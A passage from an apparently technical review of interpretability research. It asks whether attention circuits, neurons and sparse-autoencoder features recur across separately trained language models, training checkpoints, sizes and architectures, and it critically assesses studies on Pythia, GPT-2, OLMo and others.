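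Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar variation in the 50 Pythia runs. They gave each model a prompt with one correct next token and searched for the first checkpoint at which the model ranked that token highest. In one task, the model had to complete the second copy of a string of digits. All ten runs at both 160 million and 410 million parameters eventually succeeded, but at widely varying training steps. Some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average. Most runs about the size of GPT-2 Small failed the harder task of working out who receives an object.

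Success usually came suddenly, between one checkpoint and the next. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint just before success and replaced the attention pattern of one head at a time with that head's pattern from the checkpoint just after. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together recovered most of the improvement, although everything else came from the earlier checkpoint. In the digit task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that found the token to copy.

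The patching is good evidence that learning where to attend was the last obstacle. It doesn't show that the whole skill lies in the attention patterns, because the earlier checkpoint may already have contained everything else. The researchers also chose the 16 heads using the same prompt on which they measured the improvement. The model succeeded on different prompts for the same task at different training steps, and the sets of important heads overlapped by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.05 for heads chosen at random. Some of the apparent randomness may therefore come from the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the initial weights, but these seeds also change the data.

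### How regular and random timing fit together

Previous-token heads are useful in almost any text, so training constantly encourages them to form. Trott also recorded only the strongest one in each model, so one such head is enough, out of 24 heads in the smallest Pythia model or 384 in the 410-million-parameter one. Identifying who receives an object requires several heads with complementary patterns and is useful in far fewer sentences.

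Over the whole of training, the same random process can make one ability seem to appear on schedule and another at random, depending on the average wait. Suppose that a run has the same small probability of acquiring an ability at every step. If the average wait is 1,000 steps, more than 99% of runs will have the ability by step 5,000. If it is 100,000 steps, about a tenth of runs will have it by step 10,000, and about a quarter will still lack it when training ends at step 143,000.

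Baherwani and colleagues found some support for the idea in small transformers trained on artificial tasks, though real training is not this simple. In one task, each output depended on 3 of 16 input digits, and the model had to learn which ones. It learned the outputs one at a time, in sudden jumps, and in a different order with each seed. The task was much harder with longer inputs and easier with more heads. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right digits, the model learned almost at once. They suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is likely to find one sooner. That would also explain why larger Pythia models acquire both simple heads and harder skills earlier.

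The question-forming models that scored 0% need a different explanation, because they had already learned a rule that fitted the question examples, and longer training might not have changed it. So when a circuit is missing from a second run, the run may not have learned the task yet, in which case later checkpoints may contain the circuit. If the run has instead solved the task in another way, a researcher would have to look for a different mechanism.

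## Comparing neurons and features between separately trained models

Researchers can compare attention patterns directly between runs, but they must match up neurons and residual stream coordinates before comparing them. To match neurons, they usually look for pairs that activate on the same text.

### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran 100 million tokens through GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it best. A search through tens of thousands of candidates will find some correlation by chance. They therefore repeated it with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted the result:

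excess correlation = best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture

They averaged this over the other four models and called a neuron universal if the average exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160m and about 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) counted matches between pairs of GPT-2 Small models three-quarters of the way through training. They found that 11.3% of neurons were universal at a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

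Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that responds to them. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, to plurals, or to medical text. Nearly all universal neurons in the later layers raise or lower the scores of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Gurnee and colleagues also described "entropy neurons", which make the model less confident. An entropy neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream that barely affects any token's score directly. This vector causes the final normalisation to shrink everything else in the stream, which brings the scores closer together.

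In all five GPT-2 Medium models, each trained from a different seed, neurons that promote a set of tokens became more common from about halfway through the layers, and neurons that suppress a set became much more common at the very end. This pattern held without matching individual neurons between models. A researcher could expect it in a sixth seed even though about 99% of that model's neurons would have no close counterpart in the others.

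Nandan and colleagues report that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint they examined. They also report that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others had very little effect. The second result needs checking, because the other neurons make up about 94% of the total and removing them should nearly disable the MLPs.

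### Shared neurons in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared models with up to 30 billion parameters from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5). They paired two neurons if each was the other's best match. The number of pairs grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons would give about four times as many pairs, so the fraction of neurons with a match would fall by about 60%. Untrained networks produced few pairs and no such trend. But a mutual best match isn't necessarily close, so these counts aren't comparable with the percentages for GPT-2.

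To explain the trend, Dravid and colleagues propose that features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most useful features each get a neuron almost to themselves, and such neurons look alike in any model. Less useful features share neurons in combinations that vary from model to model. If the usefulness of the r-th most useful feature is proportional to r^(−β), the number of features with their own neuron grows as N^(1/β) for N neurons. The measured powers imply a β between about 1.4 and 2, but nobody has measured β independently, so the fit is weak support for the theory. The theory also predicts that shared neurons should become more selective in larger models while the rest do not. This prediction held on several rough measures of selectivity, which is better support.

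One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B identified JavaScript in a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.98 out of 1. An unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

### Readable neurons and recurring neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counted positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

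These figures measure how readable a model's neurons are, not whether a second training run would produce the same ones. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* does compare neurons between models, but only between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the neurons already correspond by number.

Other studies compared models without pairing their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, although the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. Cammarata trained an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found it readable at every size. The small versions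 had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had a neuron for each kind.

That example suggests how most of a model's neurons can be easy to interpret even when few of them appear in other models. If one model has a single car neuron and another has separate neurons for vans and taxis, all three are easy to interpret, but the car neuron won't correlate closely with either of the others.

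### Finding the rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment is the standard way to find a rotation that relates two residual streams. It has three steps:

1. Run the same text through both models, record the residual stream at the same layer and subtract each model's average. This gives two tables, A and B, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate.
2. Look for the orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that minimises the squared difference ‖BR − A‖².
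3. Rotation doesn't change the size of B, so this is equivalent to maximising the overlap tr(RᵀBᵀA). Factorise BᵀA by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal. The best rotation is R = UVᵀ.

McCann used this method to move sparse autoencoders between nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random seeds, whose residual streams have 512 coordinates, and between several copies of a tiny transformer trained to track nested brackets. McCann scored the transfers by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

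| Autoencoder applied to another seed | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Without alignment | Negative at every internal layer | −2.11 to 0.75, negative from the third layer on |
| After one rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

For the bracket model, the rotated scores are within 0.025 of the autoencoder's score on its original model. The paper's abstract states this as a general result, but the detailed figures support it only for the bracket model.

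### How random is the rotation?

McCann argues that the rotations between Pythia seeds are uniformly random, meaning that training is equally likely to produce any orientation. The first piece of evidence is their distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector where it is:

‖R − I‖² = tr(RᵀR) − 2tr(R) + tr(I) = 2d − 2tr(R)

In a random rotation, each diagonal entry is as likely to be positive as negative, so the trace tr(R) is close to zero. With d = 512, the distance is then about √1024 = 32. Geometrically, a random rotation moves each of the 512 axes to roughly a right angle from where it started. Each axis moves a distance of about √2, so the squared distances add up to about 1,024. The measured average was 31.99.

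The second piece of evidence is that the eigenvalues of R, which lie on a circle, are distributed as they would be for random rotations. But a matrix that isn't random can pass both tests. For example, the matrix that shifts every coordinate along by one place and moves the last to the front has a trace of zero, so its distance from the identity is exactly 32, and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle. McCann separately showed that the fitted rotations are not close to any simple reordering, but other structured rotations could still pass both tests.

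Aligning two unrelated sets of activations can also produce a random-looking R, so such an R doesn't show that two models are similar. The evidence for similarity has to come from how well R maps one model's activations onto the other's. A useful control would be to shuffle the rows of B before fitting R, so that they no longer correspond to the same tokens as the rows of A. Dravid and colleagues ran a similar control for neurons, and their trend disappeared.

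McCann also compared an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia run at one layer. Rotation raised the explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, so by the formula above, the average axis ended up about 44 degrees from where it began. That is a large change within a single run, though it was measured on only one pair of checkpoints.

### Why did the decoder directions match?

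McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed and found that the decoder vectors matched between seeds with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers, before any alignment. If the seeds differed by a random rotation, their features should point in unrelated directions. In a randomly rotated dictionary of 4,096 features with 512 coordinates each, a vector typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with its original, and its best match among all 4,096 originals reaches only about 0.16.

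The paper gives this explanation: "The decoder columns align; the encoder reads from a rotated frame." This doesn't work, because an autoencoder reads from and writes to the same residual stream. If the stream rotates, the encoder and decoder vectors must both rotate with it.

A more likely explanation is that the autoencoders shared their random starting weights and training barely changed their decoders. McCann trained and evaluated the Pythia autoencoders on only 256 passages of 256 tokens, about 65,000 tokens in total, and does not specify their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose found far less agreement, under a stricter rule, between autoencoders trained on a single model from different starting weights. It would be strange if autoencoders trained on different models agreed much better. Retraining the autoencoders from different seeds, or measuring how far their decoder vectors moved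 during training, would test this explanation.

The restored reconstruction scores don't depend on this puzzle, but random noise can score almost as high. McCann also gave the bracket model's autoencoder noise with the same average and covariance as real activations (covariance records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together). The noise scored 0.94 to 0.98, almost matching rotated activations from another seed. So a rotation could restore most of the score by lining up the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the features agree. A more direct measure is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation.

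The evidence therefore supports the claim that the residual streams of two seeds have much in common after rotation, but not the stronger claim in the title of an accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. In the post, McCann asks others to scrutinise the claim that the rotation is random and to repeat the test on larger models, but no independent replication appears to have been published.

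Theus and colleagues provide the closest independent support. After aligning GPT-2 models, they could blend them with little or no extra loss. They used one rotation for the whole residual stream, which is a stricter requirement than McCann's separate rotation for each layer. Every layer adds its output to the same stream, so if two models differ only in their coordinates, one rotation must work at every layer.

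### Features in models of different sizes

Rotation alone can't align models whose residual streams have different numbers of coordinates. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead compared how features are arranged. They paired features that are active on the same text, then checked whether features close together in one model have partners close together in the other. Nandan and colleagues cite this work as finding significant alignment across models. McCann notes that Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps more flexible than a rotation between language models of different sizes, and used a small model's autoencoder as the starting point for training a large model's, which saved computation.

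A crosscoder removes the need to match features between models, because it is a single autoencoder trained on the activations of two or more models at once. Each feature has one activation value but a separate decoder vector for each model, so the models can have different coordinates and sizes. Researchers count a feature as shared if its decoder vector is large for both models, and as specific to one model if its decoder vector is close to zero for the other. Universal sparse autoencoders are similar, but they compute feature values from one model's activations and use them to reconstruct every model's activations.

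Training a crosscoder jointly on two models can overstate how much they share. Suppose one model has a fur detector and the other has a detector for dogs' bodies, the pair that Olah and colleagues warned against confusing. A crosscoder that can use only a few features at a time uses one fewer if it represents both detectors with a single feature, which would then look shared.

### Similar geometry and shared computation

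In 2024 Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a common statistical model of the world, even when some are trained on text and others on images. The hypothesis concerns the geometry of representations, specifically whether different models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar.

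One objection is that some measures of similarity rise with model size for purely statistical reasons. Suppose that two "models" represent n texts by independent random numbers in d coordinates. Their similarity should be zero, but in its usual form the CKA measure that Bali and colleagues used gives approximately

CKA ≈ d / (d + n)

For 1,000 texts, the CKA score between models with nothing in common is 0.34 with 512 coordinates and 0.80 with 4,096, so wider models would seem to converge. Corrected versions of CKA exist. Measures based on nearest neighbours also avoid this particular bias, but they show only local agreement. Two models could both place "cat" next to "kitten" and still arrange animals, vehicles and foods quite differently.

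Even if separately trained models really do converge on the same geometry, they could still compute and use their representations differently. In modular addition, for example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms both represent numbers on a circle but compute the sum in different ways.

McCann's bracket models provide a small direct test. After aligning the models' weights as closely as possible, McCann used the effect of ablating each of ten components in one model to predict the effects in the others. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, although the models behaved almost identically and a rotation closely aligned their residual streams. A correlation over ten components is uncertain, and poorly matched heads would also lower it. Still, this is the result one would expect if models can share a geometry but divide the computation differently among their components.

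Besides comparing the geometry of two models' representations, researchers can test whether one model can use the other's. They run the first half of one model, apply a fitted linear map to its output, and feed the result into the second half of the other. Gurnee and colleagues cite work from 2021, mostly on image models, in which such hybrids lost little performance. This shows that the second model can use what the first has computed, but the two could still have computed it in different ways.

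## Mechanisms followed through training, size and architecture

Examining a finished model can reveal its circuits, but not when they formed or whether further training would replace them. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of these questions in language models. The researchers searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. In larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, they measured only behaviour.

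### Four tasks over 300 billion tokens

At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. The four tasks were:

- Indirect object identification. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary".
- The years task, in which a war must end after it began.
- Pronouns. After a sentence about Paul that ends in "isn't", the model should predict "he".
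- Subject-verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should predict "are".

Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of text, and extra parameters sped up learning only to a point. On indirect object identification, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned earlier on average, but none of their Pythia models had more than 410 million parameters, so the two results are compatible.

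To study the mechanism behind this behaviour, Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in each circuit for specific functions. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. So did successor heads, which raise the score of "12" after "11" or "Friday" after "Thursday". Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that the model already expects to repeat, formed over the same period but at varying speeds.

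Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160m, a head in the fifth layer became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, in the sixth of twelve layers, lost that function near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer, half the network's depth away, gained it.

The algorithm for indirect object identification changed much less. It has three steps:

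1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads (which attend to an earlier copy of the current word) detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. "S-inhibition" heads use this information to steer the name movers away from "John".
3. Name movers copy "Mary", and copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

For each step, Tigges and colleagues calculated

score = effect of ablating the identified heads / effect of ablating all heads that could influence that step

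The researchers identified the heads again at each checkpoint. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores did not shift suddenly when heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the same general method persists when the heads that carry it out change. However, a score just above 50% leaves almost half the influence on a step unexplained, and any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score passed the test for the first step. The smallest of these models had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones did. Copy-suppression heads also differ between families. They help Pythia models by making the wrong name less likely, but in the original analysis of GPT-2 Small they made the right name less likely.

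Tigges and colleagues studied only one family of models, on tasks simple enough for small models, and they caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. The components in each circuit also fluctuated between checkpoints, especially in the smaller models. Some of this fluctuation may come from the search method, since repeated searches of one fixed model also give different circuits.

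### Induction heads that come and go

The 2-billion-token figure for Pythia is close to the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported for their models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE through eight to ten checkpoints each to see whether the heads that form in this period are the ones that remain. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the many MLPs in a layer, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

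A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position. Xu dates the formation of Pythia-1B's induction heads to about 6 billion tokens, but the previous checkpoint was at 1.1 billion. In a separate calibration, one head scored 125 at 2.1 billion tokens, so the first induction head probably formed between 1.1 and 2.1 billion. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, is too late to test this window.

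In Pythia-1B, five heads passed the test at 6 billion tokens and three passed at the end of training. Two heads passed both times, out of six that passed at either point, an overlap of 0.33. OLMo-1B had the same overlap, but its one early head still passed at the end and two others had joined it. The overlap in OLMoE was 0.29, and its two strongest early heads fell from scores of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Those drops are too large to be an effect of a strict threshold, which can make small changes look like turnover.

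Not all of the heads that dropped out stopped contributing. Three in Pythia-1B became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Ablating them lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens by 10 percentage points at 6 billion tokens but had no harmful effect at the end of training. The OLMoE head that fell from 156 to 1 began attending to the previous copy of the current token. Ablating it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop given that final accuracy on this artificial test was only 4–5%. The earlier head in pointer arithmetic attends in the same way, so OLMoE may partly use that version of induction, although ablation alone can't confirm it.

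Xu studied one training run per model, so which heads drop out may well depend on the seed. In all three runs, the ability appeared early while the set of heads responsible for it kept changing.

### Mechanisms that belong to a passing stage

Sometimes training replaces the method as well as the heads. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a two-layer transformer to label an item after seeing four other items with their labels. There were three possible rules for assigning labels, and the model had to infer from the examples which one applied. It formed three circuits in turn:

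1. The first ignored the examples and guessed from the new item, with 30–40% accuracy.
2. The second also used the labels in the examples, but not which items they belonged to, and reached about 75%.
3. The third joined each item to its label and reached 100%.

The second circuit works because a label can rule out an answer. In a simpler version with two rules, each rule gives every item a different label. If the new item is A under the first rule and B under the second, and A already labels a different item in the examples, the first rule can't apply and the answer must be B. A researcher who stopped training at 75% would have found a real circuit that further training would soon replace. When the model had several heads, accuracy rose more smoothly but the attention patterns still changed abruptly, so a smooth learning curve doesn't rule out such a replacement.

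Real language models go through a comparable stage on indirect object identification. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters all came to favour the repeated name early in training. At step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name in only 32% of sentences. The problem was not visible in the model's general loss, which fell steadily before and after that step.

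The dip occurred in nine other runs at this size that varied the whole seed, the data order or the initial weights, so it doesn't depend on one particular ordering of the text.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the wrong answers to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. They chose the heads using one group of prompts and tested them on another by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had no repeated name. They measured the correct name's score minus the repeated name's. They also found the head that most suppressed the repeated name at the end of training and followed it back through training.

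| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Change after replacing the copying heads' outputs | +0.80 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Suppressing head's attention to the second mention, at the low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| The same, at the end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Share of the gap to the final model closed by transplanting that head | 35% | 68% | 41% |

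For the transplant, the researchers copied the suppressing head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. In all three models, this reversed the average preference from the wrong name to the right one. The early model could therefore already use a suppressing head but had not yet learned one. In another test, the researchers changed the name that the copying heads read at its first mention. The heads then promoted the new name, which showed that they carry the name.

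This limits Tigges and colleagues' conclusion to the period after the circuit has formed. It does not contradict them, because they tested the three-step algorithm only at checkpoints where all its parts were present. There is less evidence from other model families. In two GPT-2 runs, information about repetition was harmful early in training, before the later suppressing head had any effect. In OLMo-1B, disrupting the second mention improved the score difference by only 0.04 early in training but reduced it by 5.1 at the end.

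A circuit can also become less important late in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the circuit for indirect object identification in OLMo-2-1B had a high necessity score (50–70%) from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, at about 4 trillion. The score fell to 9–13% after a final stage that used about 51 billion tokens of curated text and a declining learning rate. The data and the learning rate changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The model may have kept the circuit but gained other components that can take over when researchers remove it.

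### Features over the course of training

Following a feature through training is harder than following an attention head, because sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint would learn partly different features. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using a crosscoder and treating the checkpoints as if they were different models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses the same approach. A feature is emerging if its decoder vector grows from almost zero over the checkpoints, and fading if the vector shrinks.

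Ge and colleagues found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, and that more complex ones form later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a similar progression in Pythia-1B between 1 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Detectors for particular tokens gave way to detectors for grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs, and some low-level features faded. The representations kept changing after accuracy had levelled off.

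As with separate models, a crosscoder may merge two related features. If one is active early in training and the other late, the pair would look like a single feature that changed direction. Training several crosscoders with different seeds and keeping only the trajectories that recur would help detect this.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed development without a dictionary of features. They trained a two-layer transformer with 16 attention heads and no MLPs from four seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. For each head and each token in context, they calculated a "susceptibility":

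χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The covariance is taken over many small random changes to the model's weights. φ is the rise in overall loss caused by changes to that head alone, ℓ is the loss on the token and L is the average loss. A negative value means that changes which damage the head also tend to make the token less likely, so the head probably supports that prediction. A positive value suggests that the head opposes the prediction.

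Each token then has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Wang and colleagues plotted the tokens so that those with similar values were close together. Tokens that complete a repeated sequence separated from the rest as the induction circuit formed. Spaces that follow many other spaces grouped into a "spacing fin", which suggests that the model learns to count them, though the researchers could not explain how.

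The overall layout was similar across all four seeds, but the heads differed. Two seeds had two induction heads, and the other two had only one. The fin developed in every seed, but it first broke away from the main body of points in only two.

In the main seed, 95% of the variation lay along a single direction, which mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole support or oppose a token. This makes the resemblance between the plots less surprising. Wang and colleagues also compared the plots by eye. The second-largest direction of variation is better evidence, because in every seed it separated the induction circuit's heads, whichever they were, from the others.

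### Different architectures

None of Xu's three models had an attention sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint. In OLMo-1B, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, while in OLMoE and Pythia-1B it rose gradually. Xu attributes the smoother rise in OLMoE to its mixture-of-experts architecture, but the study covers only one run of each model, so the difference could have other causes.

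A companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), reports that circuits for more complex tasks differ among the same three models. If this also holds at much larger sizes, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4. The paper suggests that mixture-of-experts models might still tend to build such circuits on previous-token heads, but this is only a hypothesis because OLMoE is the one mixture-of-experts model in the study.

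The broadest comparison that extends beyond transformers concerns behaviour. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained six small models of each of three designs: Pythia (a transformer), Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text instead of attending back to earlier tokens. The three designs received the same text at the same training steps.

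Michaelov and colleagues compared each model's predictions with n-gram probabilities, which estimate the next word from the previous n − 1 words using counts from the training text. In every design, the predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of models with different designs had a correlation of at least 0.93. Public Pythia and GPT-2 models went through the same phases, though at different steps. This order fits *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, which describes a phase of learning statistics followed by a phase of learning features.

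Such high correlations are weak evidence about mechanism. Word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity of meaning together explained 86–98% of the variation in predictions at their peak, so any two systems that had learned these statistics would agree closely. The new models also trained on only about 2 billion tokens, roughly the point at which induction heads appear in Pythia. Their smaller batches may have made these heads appear earlier, but Michaelov and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. They leave open whether Mamba and RWKV have anything like the circuits that predict two-word sequences in transformers.

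Mamba and RWKV don't have ordinary attention heads, so researchers can't settle this by comparing attention patterns. They would have to compare features that are active on the same text, or test whether an intervention on one design has the same effect on another.

### Emerging at the same time

In Pythia, previous-token heads, induction heads, successor heads, name movers and above-chance scores on multiple-choice tests all appear between roughly 1 and 8 billion training tokens. Tigges and colleagues argue that the heads are responsible for the new abilities because they form at the same time or just before. The timing alone is weak support, since almost any two changes in this period would seem connected, and both could result from a third. The researchers' interventions are stronger evidence, but they show only what a head contributes at a given checkpoint, not what caused it or another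 head to form.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. This would explain why skills appear at similar times in Pythia models of different sizes, which all learn from the same data. If so, two skills could appear together because they are useful about equally often, even if neither depends on the other.

Suppression may develop after copying because it becomes useful only once the model has begun to copy the wrong name, or the training text may favour that order for some other reason. Dahiya and Blondin note that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data, or interfering with copying during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

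## Experiments that change what the training data contain

Checkpoints show the order in which mechanisms form, but not whether the training data caused that order. To find out, researchers change the data, train the model again and compare the results.

### Clustered and rare items

In an early study of this kind, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) measured behaviour and did not look for circuits. They trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character for the model to label. Each of the about 1,600 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels in its weights. If the ninth character had already appeared in the sequence, the model could also copy its label from there. Copying is a form of in-context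 learning, which means using examples in the input without changing the weights.

Chan and colleagues separated the two abilities by testing the models on unfamiliar characters, with labels assigned afresh in each sequence. The models did better on this test when more of their training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the ninth character had already appeared three times. They also did better when the training data contained more kinds of character, each appearing less often. Both changes made the models worse at memorising labels.

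One model could do both well only when some characters were much more common than others, as some words are in natural language. The balance was best when the frequency of the r-th most common character was proportional to 1/r. Even then, the model memorised only the common characters. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters did not learn in context from the same data, so the architecture mattered too.

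### Copying by content or by position

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, designed a copying task with two solutions that are easy to tell apart. A special trigger token, T, appears twice in each sequence. After the second T, the model must predict A, the token that followed the first. All the other tokens are random, and in training the two stretches of random tokens always have the same length. With three tokens in each, the sequence looks like this:

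· · · T A · · · T

An induction head finds A by its content, but a model can also learn a positional shortcut. Whenever the second T is at position 9, A is at position 5, so the model can copy whatever is there. Both methods give perfect accuracy in training. They give different answers if the first T moves:

· T A · · · · · T

The induction head still copies A, now at position 3, while the shortcut copies the random token at position 5.

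Kawata and colleagues proved which solution dominates early in training. Their proof covers a one-layer transformer that receives each token together with the one before it, and takes one large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices. The resulting attention weights are roughly a sum of shortcut terms and an induction term. Suppose that stretches of length ℓ occur with probability q_ℓ. Each length needs its own shortcut, because it puts the answer in a different place, and the strength of that shortcut is roughly proportional to q_ℓ/ℓ. The induction term is the same for every length, so the contributions from all the lengths add up. The strength of the strongest shortcut relative to the induction term is therefore

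R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ)

If every stretch has length 3, R is 1. If lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, R is 0.27, and if lengths 13 to 18 are equally common, it is 0.20. Varying the lengths therefore favours the induction head, as does making them longer. Using several trigger tokens works against the induction head because it divides the induction signal among them. With n triggers, the model copies correctly for all arrangements if R is below a threshold proportional to 1/n, and fails for some arrangements if R is above a second threshold, also proportional to 1/n.

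The less-used solution remains in the weights. A model trained only on length 3 had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a weaker induction term. A researcher who looked only for signs of induction in the weights could therefore find them in a model that mostly uses the shortcut.

Experiments supported the theory. Accuracy on sequences with a shifted trigger rose as the range of training lengths widened. Models that failed often copied the token at the halfway position, or the one at the position the answer held in the shortest training sequences, as the theory predicts. Kawata and colleagues also fully trained a three-layer transformer with MLPs using AdamW, without supplying the previous token, and found a similar but less sharp transition. The theory and these models use absolute token positions, so a model that encodes relative positions might learn different shortcuts.

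### Hidden structure shared across a text

*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) argues that three common findings, induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect, have a single source in the data. A function vector is an activation that carries a task the model has inferred from examples in its input. In the Hydra effect, later components compensate when researchers ablate an earlier one.

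Rohweder and colleagues generated sequences in segments. Each segment had its own hidden variable, influenced by another that was shared across the whole sequence, like the topic of a document. The last token of a segment depended on both variables. Earlier segments gave evidence about the shared variable, which helped to predict later segments. The researchers also made a "flat" version of the data, which lacked the shared variable but had the same surface statistics.

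Models trained on the hierarchical data developed induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect for individual heads. Measures of all three were close to zero in models trained on the flat data, and the differences were large and consistent across seeds. The Hydra effect for whole layers was weaker, and the difference between the two groups of models was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

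A larger experiment compared models trained on two artificial languages. One language had a grammar with nested sections and sentences, while in the other each token depended only on the few before it. The model trained on the grammar developed induction heads at about step 6,000, on a trajectory similar to that of OLMo-1B, which learned from natural text. The other model developed none of the three mechanisms.

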